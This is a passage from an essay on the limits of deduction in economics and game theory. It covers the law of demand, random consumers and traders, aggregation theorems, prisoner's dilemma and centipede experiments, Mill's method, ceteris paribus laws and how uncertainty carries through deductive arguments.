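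The exception matters for policy because governments often subsidise staple foods to improve the diets of the poor. Jensen and Miller studied the same trial in *Do Consumer Price Subsidies Really Improve Nutrition?* They found no evidence that the vouchers improved nutrition, and for some households it may have got worse.

### Choosing at random

In 1962 the American economist Gary Becker deduced that the law of demand holds, at least on average, without assuming that people have any preferences at all. He imagined consumers who choose at random among the baskets they can just afford.

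Suppose each consumer has £10 and is equally likely to choose any point on the budget line. When bread costs £1, a consumer can buy anything from 0 to 10 loaves, and the average is 5. When bread costs £2, no one can buy more than 5 loaves, so the average falls to 2.5.

Individuals may still violate the law of demand. If someone makes a new random choice at each price, there is a one in four chance that she will buy more bread after the price doubles. *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior* (Peck, 2004) describes a simulation that gave 43 random consumers $100 each. On average they bought 14.5 units of a good at $4, 22.7 at $2 and 42.6 at $1. Yet of the 14 people whose choices Peck lists, four bought less when the price fell from $2 to $1. The deduction applies to the average over many people, and a small group may depart from it.

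Becker also considered consumers who stick to their habits. Suppose people's usual purchases are spread evenly from 0 to 10 loaves, and they stick to them whenever they can afford to. When the price doubles, anyone who bought more than 5 loaves has to cut back to 5 or fewer. If nobody else changes, the average falls from 5 to at most 3.75.

The result for random consumers needs a premise about how they choose. Suppose a consumer spends a share *s* of her income *I* on bread at price *p*. She then buys *sI*/*p* loaves. If the average share stays the same when the price changes, average purchases must fall as the price rises. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the shares can follow any distribution that prices and income do not affect, not only the even spread that Becker assumed.

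The £22 household violates this premise. It spent £6 on bread at the lower price and £18 at the higher one. Its spending on bread tripled while the price only doubled, so it bought half as much again. The randomness of Becker's "random" consumers is therefore restricted, because a higher price must not lead them to spend a larger share of their money on bread. Hungry people may do this, and people may do the same with wine if they take a high price as a sign of quality.

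Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2018), in *Law of Demand and Stochastic Choice*, prove a more general result that includes a version of Becker's case. Their consumers choose partly at random but follow a consistency rule and never pick a basket when they could have more of everything. On average, they buy less of a good when its price rises if the good is normal, so the result still needs a premise about income effects even though choice is partly random. A fixed average share makes every good normal, because people who spend a quarter of their money on bread buy more bread when they have more money.

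Even so, this may be the best result that deduction has produced about demand. It relies mostly on the arithmetic of budgets, and people can check its remaining premise against spending records. It also weakens a common argument for rational choice. If people choosing at random would produce a falling demand curve, finding one is little evidence that people choose carefully. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati, 2011) surveys six experiments that used Becker's model as the alternative to rational choice, and concludes that saying people behave "as if" they were rational is a weak defence of rational choice.

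The arithmetic works only when a higher cost puts options out of reach, as Econlib points out. If neighbours start to frown at people who drop litter, littering becomes more costly, but everyone can still do it, so people who chose at random would litter as much as before.

### Random traders

The economist Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, objected that Becker had taken prices as given. According to *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013), Kirzner accepted that random consumers would respond to a price change, but held that Becker could not explain how the price came about. Kirzner thought people have to notice that their plans have failed and make better ones for prices to form.

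Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment in 1993 that seems to answer him. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Vernon Smith had found in 1962 that people trading this way soon reach prices close to equilibrium, the price at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Gode and Sunder replaced the people with computer programs that chose their bids and asks at random. Each buying program had a value for each unit, each selling program had a cost, and none could trade at a loss. Prices still approached equilibrium, and the programs made nearly all the possible gains from trade. When the programs were allowed to trade at a loss, prices did not settle.

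Gode and Sunder's experiment is about how prices form, and later work has limited what it shows even about that. It is not evidence for the law of demand, because they assigned the values themselves, and ranking any values from highest to lowest gives a curve that slopes down.

In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that random traders come close to the equilibrium price only when the supply and demand curves have suitable shapes. Suppose ten sellers each have one unit that costs them £50, and five buyers each value a unit at £150. Five sellers will be left without a buyer, so human sellers undercut one another until the price is near £50. Random sellers do not undercut anyone, and they often trade well above £50.

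Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat argued in 2007 that prices in the original simulations did not really converge. They also objected to describing the ban on losses as a budget constraint. A buyer with £200 can afford to pay £160 for something worth only £150 to her. A program that never does this is following a rule of good sense that Gode and Sunder built into it. Kirzner's objection therefore still partly holds, although the experiment shows that traders need much less foresight than one might expect.

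### Adding people together

Total demand can slope up even if no good is inferior and everyone is consistent. Suppose a farmer owns ten units of bread, a butcher owns ten units of meat, and meat always costs £1 a unit. The farmer likes to eat two units of bread with each unit of meat, and the butcher likes two units of meat with each unit of bread. Each spends the full market value of what he owns.

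| Price of bread | Farmer's bread | Butcher's bread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 6⅔ | 3⅓ | 10 |
| £2 | 8 | 2½ | 10½ |

When the price of bread rises, the butcher eats less of it. The farmer owns the bread, so the higher price makes him richer and he eats more. His increase is larger than the butcher's reduction, so total demand rises. At £1, the two men want exactly the ten units of bread that exist. At £2, they want more than ten, which would push the price further above £1.

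Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how far this can go. Their theorem is about excess demand, the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they own. If everyone has consistent, well-behaved preferences, total excess demand must meet three conditions:

1. It does not jump when prices change slightly.
2. It stays the same if all prices double, because the value of what people own doubles too.
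3. At any prices, the value of what people want equals the value of what they own.

The theorem is that there are essentially no other conditions. For any pattern of excess demand that meets these three, some economy with as many people as goods, all with well-behaved preferences, produces exactly that pattern as long as no price is too close to zero. Its demand curves may rise and fall several times, and it may have many equilibrium prices, or none that the market would return to after a disturbance.

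Consistency restricts only each person's substitution effects. Income effects depend on what people own and what they like, and the theorem allows any combination of possessions and tastes. Economists therefore cannot deduce the law of demand for a whole market just by assuming that everyone in it is rational.

The theorem does not imply that real markets behave strangely. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer cite studies of several markets in which demand slopes down. Jensen and Miller did not expect Giffen behaviour in a whole market, because most buyers are too rich or too poor for it. To derive the law of demand for a market, economists need a premise about how people's circumstances vary. In 1983 Werner Hildenbrand proved that total demand slopes down if people have the same tastes, their incomes are fixed, and there are fewer people at each higher level of income. Actual incomes don't quite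 fit the last condition, because there are usually fewer people at the very bottom than just above it.

In 1991 Wolfgang Härdle, Hildenbrand and Michael Jerison replaced this premise with one they could test on British household spending. Market demand obeys the law if income effects, averaged over all households, have a certain mathematical property. They found that the property held, and attributed this to richer households differing more from one another in what they buy than poorer households. The survey recorded each household only once, so they had to assume that households whose incomes rose slightly would spend as similar but slightly richer households already did.

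## Games: what follows once the payoffs are fixed

A shopper can take prices as given, but people who bargain or compete have to think about what others will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. It should suit deduction well, because the theorist lists every option and stipulates every preference before reasoning begins.

In the most famous game, the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold Adam and Eve in separate cells for a crime they committed together. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each cares only about spending as little time in prison as possible. We can then replace the prison terms with payoffs, numbers that are higher for outcomes a person ranks higher. Adam's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

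| | Eve stays silent | Eve confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam stays silent** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Adam confesses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

1. If Eve stays silent, Adam gets 4 by confessing and 3 by staying silent.
2. If Eve confesses, he gets 2 by confessing and 1 by staying silent.
3. So he does better by confessing whatever she does.

Eve and the other player each get more by confessing than by staying silent, whatever the other does. Game theorists say that confessing strictly dominates staying silent. Both players therefore confess and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each have got if both had stayed silent.

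Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, points out that only the order of the numbers matters, so replacing one of the 4s with 12 and the other with 12,468 would leave the game unchanged. The derivation also doesn't require Adam to have an opinion about what Eve will do.

Adam does need to assume that Eve's choice doesn't depend on his. Let *p* be the probability that Eve stays silent if he does, and *q* the probability that she stays silent if he confesses. If the payoffs measure the strength of his preferences as well as their order, his expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* from silence and 2 + 2*q* from confessing. Confessing is better if *p* and *q* are equal, but silence is better if *p* exceeds *q* by more than a half. That could happen if Eve found out what Adam had done before she chose, which is why the story puts them in separate cells.

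### Is the result a tautology?

The British economist Ken Binmore thinks it is true by definition that players confess in a prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, explains and criticises his view. Binmore fills in the payoff table by asking what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had stayed silent. If Adam would confess, Binmore writes a bigger number for confessing than for staying silent. He then does the same for the case in which Eve has confessed. On this view, the payoff for confessing is higher because Adam would confess, rather than the other way round, so if he stays silent, the game was not a prisoner's dilemma.

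Binmore is right, and Lehtinen agrees, that someone who objects "but Adam might be loyal to Eve" is describing a different game and hasn't found a mistake in the proof. But if the payoffs only record what Adam would do, the conclusion that he confesses is close to a tautology, or what Macaulay called an "identical proposition".

Hausman objects that choices cannot define preferences, because players, like voters, care about things they don't control. Adam, for example, would much rather Eve stayed silent. In another of Hausman's examples, which Lehtinen retells, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and she decides whether to accept. Darcy prefers acceptance to refusal, which helps to explain why he proposes, but he can never choose between the two himself. Hausman concludes that preferences are states of mind that, together with beliefs, explain choices.

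Binmore could answer that payoffs record what Darcy *would* choose if Elizabeth's answer were up to him. Lehtinen accepts this reading, but nobody can observe such choices, so anyone who adopts it loses the advantage of relying only on behaviour.

Lehtinen also argues that Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew Eve's choice, whereas in the game Adam doesn't know it. To get from one to the other, Binmore assumes that Adam is consistent. If he would confess on learning that Eve was silent, and would confess on learning that she had confessed, he will confess without knowing which. But in an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992, many Princeton students playing prisoner's dilemmas for money did otherwise. They cooperated (the equivalent of staying silent) 3% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 16% when they knew that the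 other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. So even if we fill in the payoffs from known choices, the last step of the derivation is a claim about how people reason, and it is false for some people.

### From years in prison to preferences

The police can decide how long Adam spends in prison, but not how he feels about it. The sentences are incentives, and they produced the payoffs in the table only because we assumed that each prisoner cares about nothing except his or her own sentence. But Adam may love Eve, be ashamed to inform on anybody, or be afraid of her brothers.

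A small change in what Adam wants can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an experimenter pays out the numbers in the table in dollars, and Adam values a dollar for Eve as much as *a* dollars for himself.

| | Value to Adam of staying silent | Value to Adam of confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Eve stays silent | 3 + 3*a* | 4 + *a* |
| Eve confesses | 1 + 4*a* | 2 + 2*a* |

If Adam values a dollar for Eve at more than 50 cents (*a* > ½), staying silent is worth more to him in both rows, so silence strictly dominates confessing. The incentives are the same as before and the proof is just as valid, but it now shows that he will stay silent. Nobody can work out *a* from the rules of the game.

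### Cooperation for money

Experimenters have had people play the prisoner's dilemma for money thousands of times. In 1995 David Sally combined 37 studies of this and similar games. On average, players cooperated 47% of the time, but the rate ranged from 5% to 97% depending on the conditions.

Some of that variation comes from the sums at stake. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, analysed 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. In one-shot games, cooperation rates depended most on risk, meaning how much a player stands to lose by cooperating when the other defects. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied the sums in three experiments with 1,993 participants. People cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. Players who cared only about their own money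 and reasoned correctly would have defected whatever the sums, since defecting pays better in every such game. Gächter and colleagues call the sums "material payoffs", which leaves open what the players wanted.

Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) acknowledge in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* that after a period of learning, the great majority of participants defect in one-shot games. They may defect because they have come to understand the game. But people who cooperate only with cooperators would also stop after meeting a few defectors, so the change doesn't prove that the participants were selfish all along.

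### Offers in fifteen societies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose both care only about their own money, and the proposer knows this. The responder will accept any positive amount, since it is better than nothing, so the proposer will offer the smallest amount possible.

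Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran this game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the results in 2001 and 2005. The sums were typically worth at least a day's local wage. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to well over half, and people in none of the societies behaved as the deduction predicts. The Machiguenga of Peru came closest. They made low offers and almost never refused one, but even they offered far more than the minimum. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered more than half on average. Among the Au and the Gnau of New Guinea, responders sometimes refused even offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on working together.

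Lehtinen notes that such results leave three possibilities. The theorist may have got the payoffs wrong or used the wrong method of solving the game, or the players may not have been rational. Binmore blames the payoffs, since game theory doesn't require people to be selfish. One can then use people's offers and refusals to measure what they wanted. But as Lehtinen points out, this measurement assumes that the theory is correct, so the same experiment cannot also test it.

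### Take or pass

In the centipede game, two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a growing sum of money, which ends the game, or passes. The version below has six moves, and Adam moves first.

| Move | Who moves | Adam gets if the mover takes | Eve gets if the mover takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adam | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Eve | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | Adam | $16 | $4 |
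| 4 | Eve | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | Adam | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Eve | $32 | $128 |

If nobody ever takes, Adam gets $256 and Eve gets $64.

Game theorists solve this game by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move back to the first. Suppose that both players want only money for themselves. At move 6, Eve gets $128 by taking and $64 by passing, so she takes. At move 5, Adam foresees this and takes, because he gets $64 by taking and only $32 if he lets her take. At move 4, Eve foresees that Adam would take and leave her $16, so she takes $32. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so Adam takes $4 at move 1, although both would have got far more money if they had kept passing.

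Each step backwards needs a further premise about knowledge. At move 5, Adam has to know that Eve is rational, and at move 4, Eve has to know that he knows it. The mathematician Robert Aumann covered all these premises by assuming common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, a game in which people move in turn and see all earlier moves ends in the backward induction outcome.

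But suppose Adam passes at move 1. Eve was sure that he was rational and that a rational player takes. She might now conclude that he is likely to pass again, in which case she should pass too. If Adam can predict her reasoning, passing was a clever move. Binmore, in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, argues along these lines that Aumann's theorem is correct but leaves out something essential. A player can judge whether to take only by asking what would happen if he passed, and Aumann insisted that his conclusions don't cover that.

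Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, answered with a proof that doesn't mention what players would do at moves they never reach. The proof assumes it is common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally whenever they actually have to move. If the last move that play could reach under this assumption isn't move 1, a player must have passed just before it. That player knew the game would go no further, and would have got more by taking. Passing was therefore irrational, which contradicts the assumption, so play cannot get beyond move 1.

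The proof is valid, but it makes the assumption look even stronger. Asheim (1999) contrasts Aumann's theorem with an opposing result by Elchanan Ben-Porath. Ben-Porath's players are certain at the start that everyone is rational, but people can be certain of something false, so Eve can change her mind when Adam surprises her. Aumann's players *know* that everyone is rational, and nobody can know something false. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), Binmore later allowed that Aumann's claim holds under a suitable interpretation of "knowledge". Real players are at best in the position of Ben-Porath's, since nobody can directly observe what an opponent is thinking.

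Doubt about the opponent doesn't have to be large to change what a selfish player should do. With these sums, someone who passes gets half as much as by taking if the opponent takes next, and four times as much if the opponent passes and the player then takes (or, for Adam at move 5, if Eve passes at the end). If the opponent passes with probability *r*, passing is better when

½(1 − *r*) + 4*r* > 1,

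which means when *r* is greater than 1/7. So at every move except the last, a perfectly selfish player should pass if there is more than about a 14% chance that the opponent will pass too.

### Students and grandmasters

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reported the first well-known experiment. Students played ten games each, against a new opponent every time. In most sessions the first mover could take 40 cents, leaving 10 cents for the other player. The first mover took the money immediately in only 37 of 662 games. McKelvey and Palfrey explained this by assuming that a small percentage of players were altruists, who always pass instead of taking the money. Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science* (1994) described how this gives selfish players a reason to imitate altruists for a while, because an opponent who expects another pass may pass as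 well.

In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play the game. Such players are used to reasoning backwards and know that their opponents are too. This time 69% of first movers ended the game at the first move, including all 26 grandmasters. In a separate lab experiment, students were about ten times as likely to end the game at the first move against chess players as against other students. The students presumably cared as much about money in both cases, so their beliefs about their opponents must have made much of the difference.

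Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, then repeated the chess experiment at two American tournaments, using the sums in the table above, and got almost the opposite result. The first player took at once in only 3.9% of 102 pairs, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did so. The difference is hard to explain because they had followed the earlier design closely. Their players may have been used to making deals, since chess players sometimes agree in advance to draw a game or share prize money. One grandmaster said his opponent was probably a fellow chess player and a friend: "I can trust him. I will continue."

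Passing at move 1 also earned first movers more money, an average of $44.85 compared with $4 for taking. Someone who wanted only money, and who knew how people at these tournaments played, would have passed. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem, which assumes common knowledge that everyone will play selfishly and rationally. The players had no such common knowledge, so the theorem couldn't predict what they would do.

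Motor racing provides a test outside the laboratory, because the timing of pit stops has a similar structure to the centipede game. In *Implicit Centipedes*, Dagaev, Starikov and Vasiliev (2026) found that some teams consistently stopped close to the best time in theory, while others were far from it, and that this difference was associated with how often the teams succeeded.

### Bad theory or wrong payoffs?

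When people cooperate in a dilemma or pass in a centipede game, one can say either that game theory has failed, because people don't reason as it assumes, or that the theorist wrote down the wrong payoffs, because people care about more than their own money. Theorists can always give the second explanation if they may choose the payoffs after seeing the results. Binmore himself makes this point about backward induction, and for that reason doesn't treat it as a tautology. To decide between the explanations, we need evidence about people's preferences or reasoning from outside the game in dispute.

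Levitt and colleagues tested the same chess players' reasoning with "race to 100". Two players take turns to add a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The loser gets nothing, so neither player has a good reason to play badly out of kindness or trust. Working backwards from 100 shows that a player who reaches 90 can guarantee a win, as can one who reaches 80, 70 and so on down to 10. In 57% of pairs, one player reached 10 and made no mistake after that. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals were the less obvious 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of pairs solved the game from the start.

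Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none took the $4. So an inability to reason backwards doesn't explain why those ten passed.

Eve's last move in the centipede game is evidence about her preferences, because she no longer has to predict what Adam will do. She can take $128 and leave Adam $32, or pass, which gives her $64 and Adam $256. In this experiment, 37% of the players who reached this move passed. Some may have been confused, but the two perfect reasoners who reached it also passed. The simplest explanation is that some people wanted to reward an opponent who had trusted them, in which case the sums of money were not their payoffs.

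But mistakes matter too. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) tested a version of the game in which the total amount of money stayed the same, so passing could no longer make both players richer, and taking at once was also the fair outcome. Participants still often failed to take at the first move, which altruism and fairness don't explain well.

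In the ultimatum game, experimenters can separate generosity from fear of refusal by taking away the responder's right to refuse. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered 40% on average in the ordinary game. Christoph Engel found in a 2011 meta-analysis that people gave about 28% when the other player had no say. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in other ways, but it suggests that fear of refusal accounts for some, though less than half, of what proposers offer.

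Another good test is to measure someone's preferences in one game and use them to predict what the same person does in another. In 2011 Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann did this for a popular theory that people dislike unequal outcomes. The theory predicted the group's behaviour fairly well, but the payoffs that fitted a person's choices in one game were a poor guide to that person's choices in the next.

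### Truces in the trenches

Political scientists and economists often use the prisoner's dilemma to explain events outside the laboratory. Northcott and Alexandrova examined what is probably the best-known attempt. In the First World War, opposing soldiers on the Western Front often agreed informally not to shoot at each other, despite pressure from their commanders. In 1984 the political scientist Robert Axelrod explained these truces as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same units faced each other for weeks, so each side could punish the other for an attack. Axelrod's preferred strategy was tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

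A prisoner's dilemma played once has one solution, but a dilemma repeated with no fixed end has many. These include constant fighting and a lasting truce, so the deduction alone doesn't predict a truce. Axelrod got his prediction by adding tit for tat, a strategy that had won a tournament between computer programs. But soldiers in the First World War trenches typically retaliated about three times as hard as the original attack, and small breaches of the truce were common, although two sides playing tit for tat should never have any.

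Axelrod's best evidence is how the truces ended. Commanders began to order raids on enemy trenches and demanded prisoners or casualties as proof. Soldiers had been able to fake attacks by shooting to miss, but they could not fake a raid, so they could no longer keep the peace. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that the soldiers understood this at the time, and that many predicted it, so the theory added nothing to what the soldiers' letters already showed.

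They also point out that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and that the dilemma does not explain why some parts of the front had them and others didn't. They admit that one case cannot show that the model never explains anything, but they found few other detailed attempts to apply it to real events. The historian Tony Ashworth, whose research Axelrod had relied on, explained why truces varied along the front. From letters, regimental archives and interviews with veterans, he found that truces were overwhelmingly between ordinary units. Elite units, which had different attitudes to the war and different incentives, mostly kept fighting.

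## From "always" to "usually"

Claims about what "most" people do have held up better against the evidence than universal ones. Most people would rather have money sooner than later, for example, and markets usually sell less of a good when its price rises. Weakening "all" to "most" often turns a false claim into a true one, but many inferences that are valid for "all" are invalid for "most". Claims about "most" are also easy to misread. The great majority of truces in the trenches were between ordinary units, but it doesn't follow that ordinary units usually kept truces.

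### John Stuart Mill's answer

James Mill had deduced how rulers behave from a principle of human nature, and Macaulay had replied that such principles are either empty or false. James's son, John Stuart Mill, was satisfied with neither position. He complained in his autobiography, quoted in Liberty Matters' *Two James Mill Myths, Part II*, that his father had treated Macaulay's argument as "simply irrational". He began his own answer in an 1836 essay on method, the last in his *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*.

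Mill's essay returns to his father's question, whether absolute kings are likely to oppress their subjects. "Practical men" try to settle it by looking at what particular kings have done. "Theorists" look at how people behave in all sorts of situations, and deduce from this how a king will behave. Mill preferred the theorists' method, which he called *a priori*. He meant that it reasons from assumed premises, but he thought we get these premises by observing ourselves and other people.

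Mill believed that practical men could never collect enough evidence. To learn from history alone whether restrictions on trade make a nation poorer, they would need two nations alike in everything that affects wealth, except that only one restricts trade, and no such pair exists. But we can observe people's desires one at a time. Economists therefore imagine someone who always seeks as much wealth as possible, held back only by his dislike of work and his wish to enjoy expensive things now, and they deduce what he would do. Mill said that no economist was ever so absurd as to think real people are like this. The deduction establishes only a tendency, which is what a cause would bring about if no other cause interfered.

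Other causes do interfere, and Mill compared them to friction, which people at first allowed for by guessing and later learned to calculate. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he criticised his father's circle for deducing conclusions about government from a single motive, as if they were doing geometry. He thought that allowing for other motives afterwards was not enough, because theorists tend to underrate whatever they have left out.

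Even so, he did not expect a fuller theory to produce reliable forecasts. He wrote that a deductive social science "cannot be a science of positive predictions, but only of tendencies". Mathematicians could not calculate exactly how three bodies attract one another, so he saw little hope of calculating the result of a thousand tendencies in a society. But people who know the tendencies can still guard against dangers that may never arrive, and this is also the most sensible way to use his father's essay.

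Mill's remedy for overlooked causes was to compare each deduction with what happens. Someone who has missed a cause may "reason justly from all the others, and only be the further wrong". Rechecking the argument will not reveal the omission, but a result that differs from the deduction might.

Scholars disagree about whether Mill thought a failed forecast counts against an economic theory or only against its application. Hausman argued in 1981 that by 1843 Mill would not count an economic claim as a law until observation had confirmed it. De Marchi (1986) replies in *Mill's Unrevised Philosophy of Economics* that Mill treated such checking as part of applying economics. On this view, a failed forecast shows that the theory left something out, not that it was wrong about the desire for wealth. The 1836 essay supports de Marchi, since Mill wrote there that testing the assumption against actual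 cases is "no part of the business of science at all". But if no failed forecast can count against the theory, it is open to Macaulay's old complaint that such a theory is as empty as saying rulers will oppress unless they abstain from oppressing.

Mill also needed a premise about how causes combine. He thought that the effect of several social causes is exactly the sum of their separate effects. Hausman (2023), in *Inexactness in Economic Theory*, gives an example. Suppose sales of a good fall by 1,000 units for each dollar added to its price, and rise by 200 for each dollar added to a rival good's price. If the first price rises by $5 and the second by $10, sales should fall by 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000 units. But causes do not always add up like this. For example, the effect of pouring water over salt depends on which other chemicals are present. Hausman thinks only the success of forecasts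 based on Mill's assumption could justify it.

Sometimes, too, two motives for doing something have less effect than one. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when several Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late than before. The wish to avoid the fine should have added to their wish not to keep the teachers waiting, but they seem to have treated the fine as a price they could pay with a clear conscience.

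### When "other things being equal" is more than an excuse

Economists often qualify a law with the phrase "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*, meaning that nothing else bearing on the outcome changes. William Petty did this as early as 1662, when he predicted how new silver mines would affect the price of corn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) explains that most laws about behaviour are false without the phrase, but with it may mean only that something happens except when it doesn't. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that nobody has acceptably explained how such laws avoid being trivial.

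The phrase certainly cannot rescue every claim. Hausman's example is "other things being equal, horses have six legs", which nobody could save by blaming some interference for each four-legged horse. He thinks it is reasonable to rely on a qualified law only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is lawlike, meaning that it is the sort of statement that would be a law if it were true. "Other things being equal, this book is a Bible" is not.
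2. It is reliable. There is a range of cases that matters to the people using it in which producing the cause usually produces the effect.
3. It is refinable. Spelling out more of the "other things" makes it more reliable, and not just by striking out each case in which it failed.
4. It is excusable. Its users know enough about what interferes with it to explain its failures, and they can test these explanations in other cases.

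The law of demand meets these conditions well. Economists could say in advance that an exception was most likely among poor families who could still afford a little meat, and Jensen and Miller found one by looking there. The *Westminster Review*'s defence of James Mill meets them poorly, because its reviewer gave no account of what checks a ruler and so could have explained away any number of well-governed monarchies as exceptions.

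Hausman offers these conditions as a test of when people are justified in relying on a qualified law, and for that purpose it is reasonable to take their needs into account. A sceptic could fairly object to treating the conditions as a definition of what such a law means, because reliability depends on what the users care about, and it would be odd if a law became true because its users had modest needs.

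### Ten probable premises

A forecaster who is not certain of his premises may hope that a valid argument will at least make his conclusion about as probable as they are. The philosophers Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), worked out how far this is true. They define the uncertainty *u* of a statement as the probability that it is false. For a valid argument from premises P₁ to Pₙ to a conclusion C,

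*u*(C) ≤ *u*(P₁) + *u*(P₂) + … + *u*(Pₙ).

If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false, so the probability that the conclusion is false can't exceed that sum either.

Ten premises that are each 95% probable have an uncertainty of 5% each, or 50% in total, so they guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 50% probable. Adams and Levine add that if the argument needs every premise, the conclusion's uncertainty can reach 50%. For example, out of 100 equally likely cases, the first premise could be false in cases 1 to 5, the second in cases 6 to 10, and so on up to the tenth, which would be false in cases 46 to 50. Each premise would be false in only five cases, but there would be 50 cases in which one of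 them is false, and the conclusion could be false in all 50.

The result depends on how the errors are related:

| Errors in the ten premises | Probability that all ten are true |
|---|---|
| Never occur together | 50% |
| Are independent of one another | About 60% |
| Always occur together | 95% |

With twenty such premises, the guarantee disappears. Deducing Ann's order in the café required seven premises, including that she prefers tea and that she will order either tea or coffee. If each is 95% probable, we can be sure only that the probability of her ordering tea is at least 65%.

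An argument is much safer when it does not need all of its premises. In Adams and Levine's example, a telephone survey asks 1,000 people which political party they belong to, and 629 say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, because almost any single mistake would make this false. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats would still be true even if 29 of those 629 answers were false.

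Suppose that each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. We would expect about six of the 629 to be wrong. The probability that 30 or more are wrong is at most 6.29/30, or about 21%, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, that probability is practically zero. But as Adams and Levine point out, logic does not establish independence. If the interviewer misread the question to a whole batch of people, their answers would be wrong for the same reason. Adams and Levine call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it looks like pure logic but is worthless without an assumption such as independence.

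Mill's method gains from the same kind of redundancy. Suppose a deduction from people's motives and a study of past cases support the same forecast, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. The forecast can be wrong only if both are mistaken, and the chance of that is 4% if their errors are independent. It could be as high as 20% if they share a source of error, for example because a theorist chose the premises to fit the past cases.

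### Most of most

Even if we are certain of our "most" claims, we often cannot combine them. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. But "most A are B" and "most B are C" do not imply that most A are C, or even that any are.

Suppose a town has 1,000 households that buy bread, and 990 of them buy less when the price rises. The other ten are the poorest, and they buy more because they can no longer afford meat. So 99% of the households that buy bread buy less when its price rises, and all of the poorest households buy bread, but none of the poorest households buys less. A charity that used the 99% figure to predict what these ten households would do would be wrong about all of them.

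We can repair the inference by adding a premise. It would be enough to know that the poor households respond to prices much as the others do, but that was the point in doubt. Sometimes we can rely on the size of the groups instead. If 500 of the 1,000 households were poor, at most ten of those 500 could be exceptions, so at least 98% of the poor households would buy less.

Reasoning backwards is also risky. Suppose 1,000 shoppers know that a rival shop is cheaper, and 900 of them go there. Another 50 don't know, and stay. If *everyone* who knew had switched, we could infer that any shopper who stayed did not know. But 100 of the 150 who stayed knew, so a shopper who stayed probably did know. *Confirming Inexact Generalizations* makes the general point by measuring how true a generalisation is by the proportion of cases that fit it. "If R, then B" and "if not B, then not R" are equivalent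 when they have no exceptions, but when they do, one may hold in a far higher proportion of cases than the other.

### Majorities that go in circles

Preferences cause a further problem, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Three friends are choosing a dinner to share:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | Fish | Pasta | Curry |
| Gus | Pasta | Curry | Fish |
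| Hal | Curry | Fish | Pasta |

Fay and Hal prefer fish to pasta, Fay and Gus prefer pasta to curry, and Gus and Hal prefer curry to fish. Each friend's ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Treating "most people" as a single diner would therefore lead to the false conclusion that most of them prefer fish to curry. The arithmetic is the same as for the student who always chose the nearest meeting place, with three people instead of three days.

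So even knowing exactly what everyone wants may not be enough to predict what a group will do. If the friends vote on fish against pasta, and then on the winner against curry, they will eat curry. If they start with pasta against curry, and then vote on the winner against fish, they will eat fish. A forecast also needs a premise about the order of the votes.

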